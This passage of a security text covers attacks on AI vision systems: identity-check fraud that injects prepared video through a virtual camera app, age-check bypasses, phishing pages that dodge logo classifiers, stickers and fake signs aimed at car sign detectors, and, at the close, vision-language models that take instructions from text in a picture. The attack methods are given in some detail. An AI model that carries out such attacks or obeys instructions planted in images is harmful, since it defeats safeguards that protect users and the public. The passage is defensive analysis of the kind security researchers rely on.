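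The early recorded cases of poisoning outside the laboratory come from fields other than computer vision. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. An early version, which Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* reproduces, contains two poisoning cases. In one, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and in the other, somebody uploaded altered malware samples to a virus-sharing site. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, poisoning was nevertheless the main concern in a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and co-workers, and most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on their models.

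Stealing a model is often easy. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and co-workers, who found that 41 per cent of the machine-learning apps they examined did nothing to protect their models. A thief gains white-box access and can test any number of images at home, where the operator can't see the attempts. Even if small changes to an image never fool the model, the thief can find out which masks, photographs or odd angles do. Encryption makes copying harder, but a phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Keeping the model on a server avoids this, but the operator then has to protect every image that users send.

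Poorly protected accounts can expose the model, the code and people's images at once. Clearview AI sells face recognition to police forces and government agencies. In 2020 its source code was password-protected, but the company had configured the server to let anyone register an account. According to the case record that Hack Liberty reproduces, a researcher got in and found working credentials, copies of the company's apps and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. The researcher needed no adversarial machine learning. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) add that a criminal could have used the leaked information to download details of the model and prepare an evasion attack on a local copy.

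Some operators set no password at all. Dissent (2022) reported in *A huge Chinese database of faces and vehicle license plates spilled online* that a Chinese technology company, probably through human error, exposed a database of faces and number plates that held more than 800 million records at its peak.

An intruder who can change a system's files does not need to fool its model. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier recalls a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a gun, and asks what would happen if an intruder swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle". The network would work as before, but the system would mislabel every gun and turtle. The ZKTeco terminals in the first section allowed something similar, because anyone who guessed the network password could add a stranger to the list of authorised people. *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial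 Recognition Devices*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes how attackers could misuse the four device models it analysed.

### Presentation and injection attacks

Banks, tax offices and websites often check identity remotely. The user films their face with a phone, and software compares it with a photograph on file or on an identity document. The camera belongs to the person being checked, unlike a camera above a door.

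In a presentation attack, the attacker holds something fake in front of a real camera. According to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), a surveillance camera recorded local government employees in Wenzhou, China, clocking in for absent colleagues by showing an attendance system printed masks of the colleagues' faces.

The usual defence is a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. Some checks look for signs of paper or a screen, such as flatness, glare or a visible pixel pattern. Others prompt the user to blink, nod or open their mouth. Checking liveness is a separate task from matching faces. A matcher that recognises an employee in a good printed mask is working correctly, because the mask shows that employee's face.

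In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds images straight into the software, which gives them control over every pixel. The images never pass through a lens, so there is no paper edge or screen glare to detect.

In the best-known case, Shanghai prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, with fraud. They had operated since 2018, and their shell company had to pass the face check on a government-run platform to issue fake tax invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* and The Star (2021) relayed the story in March 2021 from a report in the Xinhua Daily Telegraph.

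ATLAS later listed the case, and Prompt Risk DB reproduces the record. The fraudsters bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market, then registered accounts in the victims' names. They also bought cheap phones with modified versions of Android and a virtual camera app, which supplies a stored video to any program that tries to use the camera. Another app turned the photographs into videos of the victims nodding, shaking their heads, blinking and opening their mouths. When the face check began, the phone's real camera never started. The platform received the prepared video and accepted that the victim was present.

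The invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or US$76.2 million. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the pair "fraudulently collect[ed]" $77 million, but this seems to confuse the value of the invoices with the proceeds. The South China Morning Post says only that the group made millions of yuan.

Experts classify this attack in different ways. AVID files it under adversarial examples. Eykholt and colleagues call it a real case of adversarial evasion, though closer to brute force than to a calculated attack. It was evasion in the broad sense, since the attackers altered what the model was shown. But they did not need the matcher to make a mistake. The video showed the victim's face, so even a matcher with perfect robust accuracy would have accepted it. The liveness check failed, and the platform wrongly assumed that the video came from a camera.

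Deepfake software has since weakened liveness checks further. Wu and Zhou had to prepare each gesture in advance, so an unexpected request might have stopped them. With a live deepfake, the attacker makes the requested gesture and the software redraws it with the victim's face. In December 2025 ATLAS added a case in which researchers at iProov, a company that sells identity checks, used this method against mobile "know your customer" checks, which financial companies use to verify new clients. They streamed the deepfake from a computer and used a virtual camera app to replace the phone's feed, according to the copy of the record in Prompt Risk DB. The system authenticated them as the victim.

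The iProov case was a test rather than a crime, and it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. SecurityBrief quotes iProov's chief scientific officer, Andrew Newell, on an "explosion" in ways to attack identity checks over the previous year. iProov profits from concern about these attacks, so its demonstration is better evidence than his remark. The demonstration and the Chinese fraud show that injection has worked against systems that required users to move, first with animated photographs and then with live deepfakes.

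Attackers may not need a deepfake if the surrounding software is weak. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023) analysed 18 Android toolkits that developers use to add face recognition to their apps, and described attacks that exploit flaws in how the apps and toolkits work together.

Device attestation addresses injection more directly than liveness checks do. A secure chip in the phone signs a statement about the software the phone is running, and the operator's server verifies the signature before it accepts any video. A phone with a modified operating system, like those in the tax fraud, should fail. Attestation doesn't stop someone from holding a mask up to an unmodified phone, so operators also need a liveness check. It also depends on the phone maker keeping its keys and software secure, and operators who enforce it strictly will turn away some honest people with old or unusual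 devices.

### Age checks and the Discord breach

Face-based age checks are easier to fool than identity checks in one respect. An impostor at a bank has to look like a particular customer, while a child trying to enter an adult website only has to look like an adult.

In July 2025, on the day Britain's Online Safety Act began to require age checks for adult content, players found that they could pass the check on Discord, a messaging platform, with a video-game character. A journalist tried it for PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification*. He pointed his phone at a close-up of Sam Porter Bridges, the hero of *Death Stranding*, whose face is modelled on the actor Norman Reedus. The check, supplied by the company K-id, required him to open and close his mouth. He used the game's facial-expression control to move the character's mouth, and passed in about thirty seconds.

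This was a presentation attack on the liveness check. The age estimate was reasonable, since the character looks like a grown man. One journalist's success isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the movement test stopped little more than still pictures.

A child who draws on a moustache causes a different failure. Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem* describes a workshop where Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, explained that liveness software inevitably fails in most such cases. The child is trying to deceive the camera with a live face, so the age model has to handle the disguise by itself.

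Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven models on three sets of photographs, simulating beard stubble, a moustache, eye make-up and lipstick. In the worst case, stubble reversed 61 per cent of the correct decisions that a person was under age. The average for stubble was 20.8 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution*. The manipulations affected female subjects more than male ones, and stubble had a particularly large effect on images of Indian people.

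A likely reason is that stubble and lipstick appear mostly on adults in the training photographs, so a model can use them as shortcuts for estimating age. Sarridis and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small extra classifier on top of the existing models with methods designed to discourage such shortcuts. Tests with a small perturbation budget would not have revealed the weakness, because a drawn beard changes some pixels a lot. But the experiment covered only the visual models, and a full age check may use other signals that catch the error.

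Children do try these tricks. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act*, a report by a British child-safety charity, found that 46 per cent of children thought age checks were easy to bypass, while 17 per cent thought they were difficult. The survey covered 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, according to Euronews (2026). One mother caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache with an eyebrow pencil, and the platform had accepted him as 15. But the Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* notes that the most common trick was entering a false date of birth, which 13 per cent of children reported. The association represents the industry, but the figure supports its point, and a better vision model can't help where a website only asks for a date of birth.

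Discord's other failure in 2025 was a data breach that did not involve a face check. Discord disclosed in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder had compromised 5CA, a customer-service supplier, to extort a ransom from Discord. The breach may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age decisions. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers claimed to have more than two million such photographs. Their figure is for images rather than users and comes from people who were demanding money, so it deserves less weight than Discord's, although Discord had its own reason to prefer a low number.

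Using a game character to pass the age check broke integrity and harmed the operator. The intruder at 5CA broke confidentiality and harmed users who had tried to follow the rules. K-id's promise not to keep selfies or documents permanently after confirming a user's age gave these users little protection, because their documents had also gone to customer service. Better age estimates might have led to fewer appeals, and therefore fewer stored documents, but they would not have made the supplier's system harder to break into.

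A strict deletion rule limits such a loss even when access control fails. In a later test with another supplier, Persona, Discord allowed storage for up to seven days, according to Fortune (2026). If documents arrive at a steady rate, a supplier that deletes them after a week holds about 2 per cent as many as one that keeps them for a year.

### What do attackers do in practice?

Apruzzese and colleagues, who work at universities and companies including Meta, compared attacks on working systems with those in academic papers. One of their cases is Facebook's defence against spam. Researchers usually assume that a single classifier reads a post and blocks or allows it, but at Facebook that classifier is the last of four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual patterns of activity.

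A spammer who wants to post a forbidden image has to get past all four layers. If Facebook blocks the post, the spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may respond by removing the post, banning the account, asking for proof that the user is human, or waiting. The first layer also makes it difficult to send thousands of slightly different images, which many black-box attacks rely on. An adversarial image that fools the final classifier is therefore only part of a successful attack.

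The phishing-page study introduced in the first section shows what attackers do to fool an image model. The detector used several image classifiers to recognise company logos, login forms and copied designs. In July 2022, among pages aimed at the 40 most commonly imitated websites, it marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected about half of these by eye, stopping once they had 100 possible adversarial examples. Most of the rest were merely unfamiliar, for example because a company had changed its logo.

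Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Sixteen left out the name and 13 left out the logo. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images. They don't need a copy of the detector, and the pages don't have to look perfect as long as some victims still type in their passwords.

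In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could query the detectors as often as they liked. Four teams succeeded for every page and detector, with the winners using 320 queries and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Academics usually measure attacks by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack was far more efficient. But it took two experts until the last day of the six-week contest, while the fourth team automated most of its work. One person working alone finished within 12 days with 608 queries. Criminals whose targets don't limit queries may prefer an attack that needs more queries but less labour.

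The research literature concentrated on a different kind of attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Images were the test data in 63 per cent of the papers, but only 20 per cent included experiments on real machine-learning systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs. The papers also used basic terms inconsistently. "White-box" attackers knew the training data in some papers but not in others, and "black-box" attackers ranged from those who knew nothing to those who had a similar model to practise on. A buyer who reads that a product withstood white-box attacks should therefore ask what the attackers knew about the model and about the rest of the system.

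The review is several years old and covers security conferences rather than the machine-learning conferences where many robustness papers appear. It says little about whether any particular paper was useful. It accepts that researchers may reasonably study an attacker with perfect knowledge, but expects companies to deal with common attacks before rare ones.

### Limiting the number of attempts

Evtimov and colleagues noticed that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component of a system and every parameter of its model. This gives the operator an advantage that robustness tests don't measure. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within five attempts and an 87 per cent chance within 100. Locking an account after a few failures can therefore protect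 it more than a modest improvement in the model would. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the Chinese tax platform appears to have had no such limit.

An operator can also look for users who repeatedly submit an image with slight changes, as a typical attack does and ordinary users rarely do. Eykholt and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, letting each attack continue until the model made a mistake. PGD needed about seven queries on average against an ordinary network and 21 against an adversarially trained one. Square Attack needed 63 and 72, respectively.

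They then added Blacklight, a detector that stores recent images and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar. PGD still succeeded before the alarm in 41 of 100 attacks on the ordinary network, but in only seven of 100 on the adversarially trained one. The two defences work well together because a robust model forces the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to detect the attack.

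An attacker who knows about the detector can hide the search among harmless images. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted 35 harmless images between rounds of the attack, PGD succeeded 25 times out of 100. With more harmless images between rounds, the attacks almost always succeeded, because the detector stored only the last 50 images. Storing more would make the attacker wait longer, but an attacker with many accounts could divide the search among them. Monitoring also cannot detect an attacker who has stolen the model and searches offline, so it depends on the access controls described earlier.

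In video, a system could also treat predictions that flicker between frames as a possible sign of attack. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial objects often fooled a model in some frames and failed in others as the view changed. However, predictions for ordinary objects also flicker in poor light or when something partly hides the object.

### Might attackers turn to the model later?

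The evidence that attackers prefer simple methods is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many sophisticated attacks go unnoticed. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These counts exclude attacks that nobody noticed. A camera that misses an intruder because of a carefully designed pattern may leave the same record as one that misses them because of poor lighting.

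The phishing study has a similar gap. Its sample contained only cases the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss a well-calculated attack, which would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Even for the 100 pages they found, the researchers couldn't rule out that someone had used gradients to choose a blur or a background. They concede that real attackers may compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could show whether this happens.

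Schneier expects most attackers to target the surrounding software, but observes that submitting a strange image to the model is much safer than breaking into a network, because it uses the system as intended. It may also scale better, since an image that works against one copy of a popular product may work against the rest, while a hacker usually has to break into computers one at a time.

Professional testers have shown that such attacks are possible. In one exercise in the early ATLAS collection, MITRE's team attacked a commercial face-identification service. The team built a substitute model from public data, used it to design a patch that would work under different viewing conditions, and made the service identify a face as a person they had chosen. In another exercise, Microsoft's testers repeatedly altered an image, in ways people could not see, until one of the company's new products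 misclassified it. Both teams had time, expertise and permission. The exercises show that commercial products had the weakness, but not that criminals would find it worth exploiting.

How much a robust model helps depends partly on what other attacks are available. In a 2022 debate on the subject among researchers and practitioners, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past its defences. His argument holds only as long as those attacks keep working. If banks adopt attestation and block virtual cameras, fraudsters will have to put something in front of a real lens, and the quality of the liveness and matching models will matter more.

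Berlin also thought that computing an adversarial example was easy, and that the hard part was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without an obvious common signature. This is software engineering, which AI agents have made much easier since 2022. Agents had already broken some published image defences by 2025, as the previous section described. If an operator leaves the model undefended because attackers have so far found easier ways in, that reason is probably getting weaker.

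## Do attacks that fool a sign detector also fool the car?

A car applies tracking and decision rules to its sign detector's output before it brakes. An attack has model-level success when the detector misreads a sign in a video frame, and system-level success when the vehicle does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop line. Researchers have mostly measured model-level success, although the public mostly worries about cars running stop signs.

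### Early tests with altered signs

The researchers behind stories such as CNET's 2017 "It is surprisingly easy to bamboozle a self-driving car" had fooled sign-reading models, not cars. They printed patterns on stickers or posters, put them on real signs, filmed the signs and ran the video through a detector from the research literature. They usually measured success as the share of frames the detector got wrong.

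These tests involved much more than changing pixels in a file, because the printed pattern had to work in daylight and from a changing viewpoint. But they left out everything that happens after detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks from 2017 to 2024 that hid or faked signs with stickers or posters. One of them, which Eykholt and co-workers published in 2018, hid a stop sign in 63.5 per cent of frames. Researchers had tried only two of the six on production cars, one on an unnamed model and the other on a Tesla.

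### From missed frames to a missed stop

Ningfei Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Irvine, first studied the gap in simulation in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed stop signs with five patterns from earlier attacks, filmed them from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the signs. Then they made a simulated car miss stop signs at the same rates. The car also ran tracking, planning and braking software, partly taken from real driving systems.

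The attacks hid the stop sign from the detector in about 45 per cent of frames on average, and the best one hid it in 71.2 per cent. Yet the car never ran the sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

Most of the missed frames came too early to matter. The 71.2 per cent is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 metres the detector didn't find the unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The stickers reduced detection only within the last 10 metres, and a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking before the stickers had any effect.

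Tracking also helps the car. One setting that the group tested drops an object only after six consecutive frames without a detection. Another of the old attacks hid the sign in 12.7 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If frames are independent, the chance that the attack hides the sign in six given consecutive frames is about four in a million.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, optimising the patterns for the distances that matter, from where the detector first detects a sign down to the braking distance. The attack in the last example now hid the sign in 94 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which raises the chance of hiding it in all six frames to 69 per cent. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car ran the stop sign every time. Across six pairings of attack and speed, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70 per cent, although the share of missed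 frames rose by only about a third. The earlier failures were therefore due in large part to how researchers had designed their patterns, and don't show that the car's software was hard to fool.

In about 47 per cent of runs, a simulated car hit a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt that earlier research had designed to fool pedestrian detectors. Redesigning the attack raised this to about 82 per cent. All these attacks assume the attacker knows the detector, and none of the tests involved a production car.

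### Four production cars

For the later study, Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular US brands. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the models, but the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, so one could read both.

The group chose three hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed patterns for each attack on two public detectors and tested whether they transferred to the cars. Three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign type gave 30 combinations. They drove past the sign three times for each combination, at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful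 if the car failed to display the sign when it should have.

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked all three times, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The speed-limit versions of those two patterns did not fool that car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models. The papers' figures were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car, and the one with the lowest, 18.9 per cent, produced one of the two successes.

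The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the original papers mostly averaged over frames, while the car tests recorded one pass or fail for each drive. The group's versions of the attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on research models, so poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the difference. With only three drives per combination, an attack that works half the time would still fail all three one time in eight. But the attacks failed on all 84 drives in those 28 combinations, and the group saw no mixed results, so luck is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

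The low speed may have made hiding a sign from the car look harder than it would be on a road. A car approaching a sign from 50 metres away has about 22 seconds to detect it at 5 miles per hour, but only 4.5 seconds at 25. The group also checked only the dashboard display, so the test didn't show whether any of the cars would have failed to stop. The group estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every sale by five brands, including one the group didn't test, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand.

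The study indicates that nobody can count on a published sticker to fool an arbitrary car, but two published patterns defeated the stop-sign function of one car from a leading brand every time. The researchers don't know why that car was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older model.

### Spatial memorisation

Part of the explanation may be that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

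Memory changes what an attacker has to do. To hide a sign, the attacker must fool the detector every time it could detect and store the sign. To fake one, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack fools each one with the same probability, independently of the rest:

| Chance of fooling each detection | Hiding a sign (all ten must succeed) | Faking a sign (one is enough) |
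|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | almost 0% | 65.1% |

An attack that hides a sign in nine frames out of ten would fail here about two times in three if the ten chances were independent. That assumption overstates the failure rate, because the same sticker in the same light tends to fool a detector repeatedly or not at all. If all ten chances always went the same way, an attack with a 90 per cent success rate would hide or fake a sign 90 per cent of the time. Real attacks should fall between these two cases.

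Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two measures. They divide the approach into n equal stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. If the detector first sees an unaltered sign at distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the software needs time t to memorise a sign, then the car has d/(vt) chances. The estimated system-level success rates are

hiding = the product of all fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

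faking = 1 − the product of all (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)).

For Eykholt's attack, the success rates in six five-metre stretches, from nearest to farthest, were 41.8, 10.0, 23.8, 65.4, 99.9 and 100 per cent, an average of 56.8 per cent. At 25 miles per hour a car covers the 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds, so if it needs one second to memorise a sign, the exponent is 2.7/6, or 0.45. The estimated chance of hiding the sign is about 10 per cent, mainly because the success rate between 5 and 10 metres is so low. A car that memorises faster would have more chances to detect the sign, which would lower the estimate further.

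Averaged over three speeds and a range of memorisation times, the estimated success rate for this attack was 6.6 per cent. The rates for two other hiding attacks fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent and from 47.5 to 5.2 per cent. These are white-box results. For transfer attacks on six research models, the average success rate fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, which is closer to the 6.67 per cent on real cars.

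The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of attacks. One team published both a hiding attack and a faking attack. In the white-box test, the hiding attack was about three times as successful by the share of frames fooled, but with memorisation, the estimated success rates were 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for faking.

Memorisation can't explain all the failed attacks, because one of the four cars didn't memorise stop signs and all six attacks on it failed. The vulnerable car did memorise them, so the two successful patterns must have hidden the sign throughout the car's approach. On a real road, a car might also get a stop sign's location from a map, which would make the sign even harder to hide. The researchers ruled this out in their tests by using temporary signs that weren't on any map.

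### Fake signs on production cars

A later study supports the prediction that faking a sign is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They designed the pictures using a public detector and tested them on production cars from two leading brands. One car displayed a speed limit of 5 kilometres per hour and the other a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of drives.

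The researchers again judged success by the car's display. They studied braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and for none of the older fakes. On real video, a detector recognised the new fake from up to 30 metres away, but an older one from only about 15. This distance matters because a car must detect a sign early enough to brake, whereas a single detection may be enough to show the sign on the dashboard.

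An attacker could put up a counterfeit sign instead, which would presumably fool most cars and drivers. The advantage of the disguised picture is that people are less likely to notice it. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent took the pictures for real signs, but only 41 per cent thought they were likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise is far from perfect.

### Attacks on distance, steering and combined sensors

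Cars also use cameras to judge distance. A stereo system compares the pictures from two cameras side by side, because a nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one. Suppose the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and their focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels. An object at 10 metres then shifts by 30 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 pixels (15 metres) and 40 pixels (7.5 metres) match just as well.

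In September 2026 the University of Florida described an attack of this kind in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger automatic braking. The researchers say that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Stripes alone may not be enough, though. In a test reported in *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 metres away produced a distance estimate of 7.1 metres, so that team turned to more elaborate designs.

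The attacker can also alter the camera itself. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) calculated where to put a small scratch on a lens or its cover so that bright light leaves a streak beside a particular vehicle. The light can come from headlights at night or reflections by day. The streak changes the distance a model estimates from a single camera's picture. On recorded driving scenes, vehicles seemed up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther away, so a car 20 metres ahead could seem 27 metres away. The scratch looks like ordinary wear, and the attacker doesn't have to be there when it takes effect.

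Some driving models turn camera images directly into a planned path, without a separate sign detector. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked such models using a screen on the back of the car in front. A camera on the lead car tracks how the car behind responds, and the screen changes its pattern to correct that car's course. In a simulator, the attack diverted the car to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The next section covers signs with written instructions aimed at models that can read.

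Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran attacks on small research vehicles moving at one or two metres per second. For most of their tests, they assumed the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software and network. The exception was an attack that projected false lane lines onto the floor, which required no access to the software. PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, disturbed the steering but also slowed the software noticeably, because it had to compute a new perturbation while the vehicle was moving. An attacker with access to the software could instead replace the steering commands after the model had produced them, which had a large effect and took almost no computation.

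Many cars combine cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Combining sensors should make attacks harder, since a sticker that hides a truck from a camera won't necessarily hide it from a laser. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, found little evidence on how well this works. Of the 48 attack studies they reviewed, 41 altered the input to a sensor and only six attacked the step that combines sensors. Sixteen recommended combining sensors as a defence but didn't test whether this would stop the attack they studied. The review's own attack, which uses infrared light against a camera and false signals against a lidar, created phantom objects that both sensors appeared to confirm, but only in simulation.

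The table sets out what each attack requires and where researchers tested it.

| Study | Attack | What the attacker needs | Test | Production car tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | Redesigned stickers that hide a sign | Access to the sign; knowledge of the detector | Video of printed signs, then simulation | No |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Older stickers that hide a sign | Access to the sign; a public detector | Rooftop drives at 5 mph | Yes, four models |
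| Ma and colleagues | Pictures that a detector reads as signs | A place near the road; a public detector | Drives past the picture; braking in simulation | Yes, two brands |
| University of Florida | Repeated patterns | A surface or projection in view of stereo cameras | Simulation; real vehicle at a test facility | No named production model |
| He and colleagues | Scratched lens | Time alone with the camera; approximate knowledge of the camera and model | Recorded scenes and real cameras | No |
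| Sun and colleagues | Screen on the car in front | A car with a screen; the victim's model or a similar one | Simulation; small model car | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Altered images and commands; projected lanes | Control of the car's software, except for the projector | Small research vehicles | No |
| Khan and colleagues | Infrared light with false lidar signals | Equipment that can reach both sensors | Simulation | No |

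The two studies on production cars measured only what the car displayed, and the studies that measured braking or steering used simulators, research vehicles or a test facility. None of them shows an outside attacker making an unmodified production car drive dangerously on a public road. They do show that several of the steps necessary for such an attack work separately.

### Misreadings without an attacker

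Driverless cars have misread roads that nobody had tampered with. After an incident on April 11, 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reviewed how its cars handled freeway closures. Five similar events followed in Phoenix on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, according to Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some cars had passed signs saying the ramp was closed.

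Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a misreading. Another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes a clearer case of correct detection followed by the wrong action. On faster roads, a car that had detected a potentially impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, which a better detector would not have fixed.

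Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the regulator's recall entry. But in November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways over repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo issued another recall while still working on a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

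A safety engineer studying these events asks how often they will happen in ordinary use and how much harm they will do. Thirteen incidents were recorded by late May, but the engineer can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. The absence of injuries is reassuring, because next month's closures will probably resemble last month's. After a software update, the engineer checks whether the rate has fallen.

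That rate doesn't limit what an attacker could cause, as explained in the first section, so a security engineer asks whether somebody could repeat the mistake on purpose and what they would need to do it. If a certain arrangement of cones leads a car into a closed lane, anyone with a few cones can set it up where and when it would do the most damage, so the lack of injuries so far is much less reassuring. After an update, the engineer checks whether someone who knows about the fix can find another arrangement that misleads the car.

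The two engineers could choose different values for the same setting. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to read a sign, and its designers must decide how many detections it needs before it memorises one. Suppose also that, in ordinary use, the detector has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real sign on each attempt and a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting a false one. If one detection is enough, the car memorises a false sign on about 1 per cent of approaches. A safety engineer would require three, because that cuts the rate to about one in eight million while the car still misses fewer than one real sign in two million.

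But if the car has to see a sign three times instead of once, an attacker who can hide the sign at each chance with 90 per cent probability would succeed 93 per cent of the time, up from 35. The success rate of an attacker who can fake a sign at each chance with 50 per cent probability would fall only from 99.9 to 94.5 per cent.

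## What changes when the vision model reads text and follows instructions?

The sign detectors in the previous section choose from a fixed list of road signs. Many newer camera systems instead use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and written requests and answers in words. Such a model can describe a street to a blind person, operate a computer from screenshots or choose a roof for a drone to land on. It can also read text in the picture and may treat that text as an instruction.

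### How a picture becomes part of the request

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text that software converts into lists of numbers. A vision-language model adds an image encoder, which typically cuts a picture into small squares and converts each square into a similar list. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares of 14 by 14, becomes 256 image tokens. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the whole arrangement as

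y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)),

where f_v encodes the image I, f_t encodes the written request p, and the language model f_l produces the answer y from both.

Developers train the language model to follow instructions in its input. If a poster in the picture contains a command, the encoder passes on its meaning, and nothing in the equation shows that the command came from the poster rather than the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as combining the data and instruction channels. The QR code that opened ZKTeco's doors exploited a similar flaw, because the database executed text that it should only have looked up. Programmers can reliably prevent that flaw by passing commands and data to the database separately. Developers can train a language model to give some parts of its input priority over others, but this doesn't provide a comparable guarantee.

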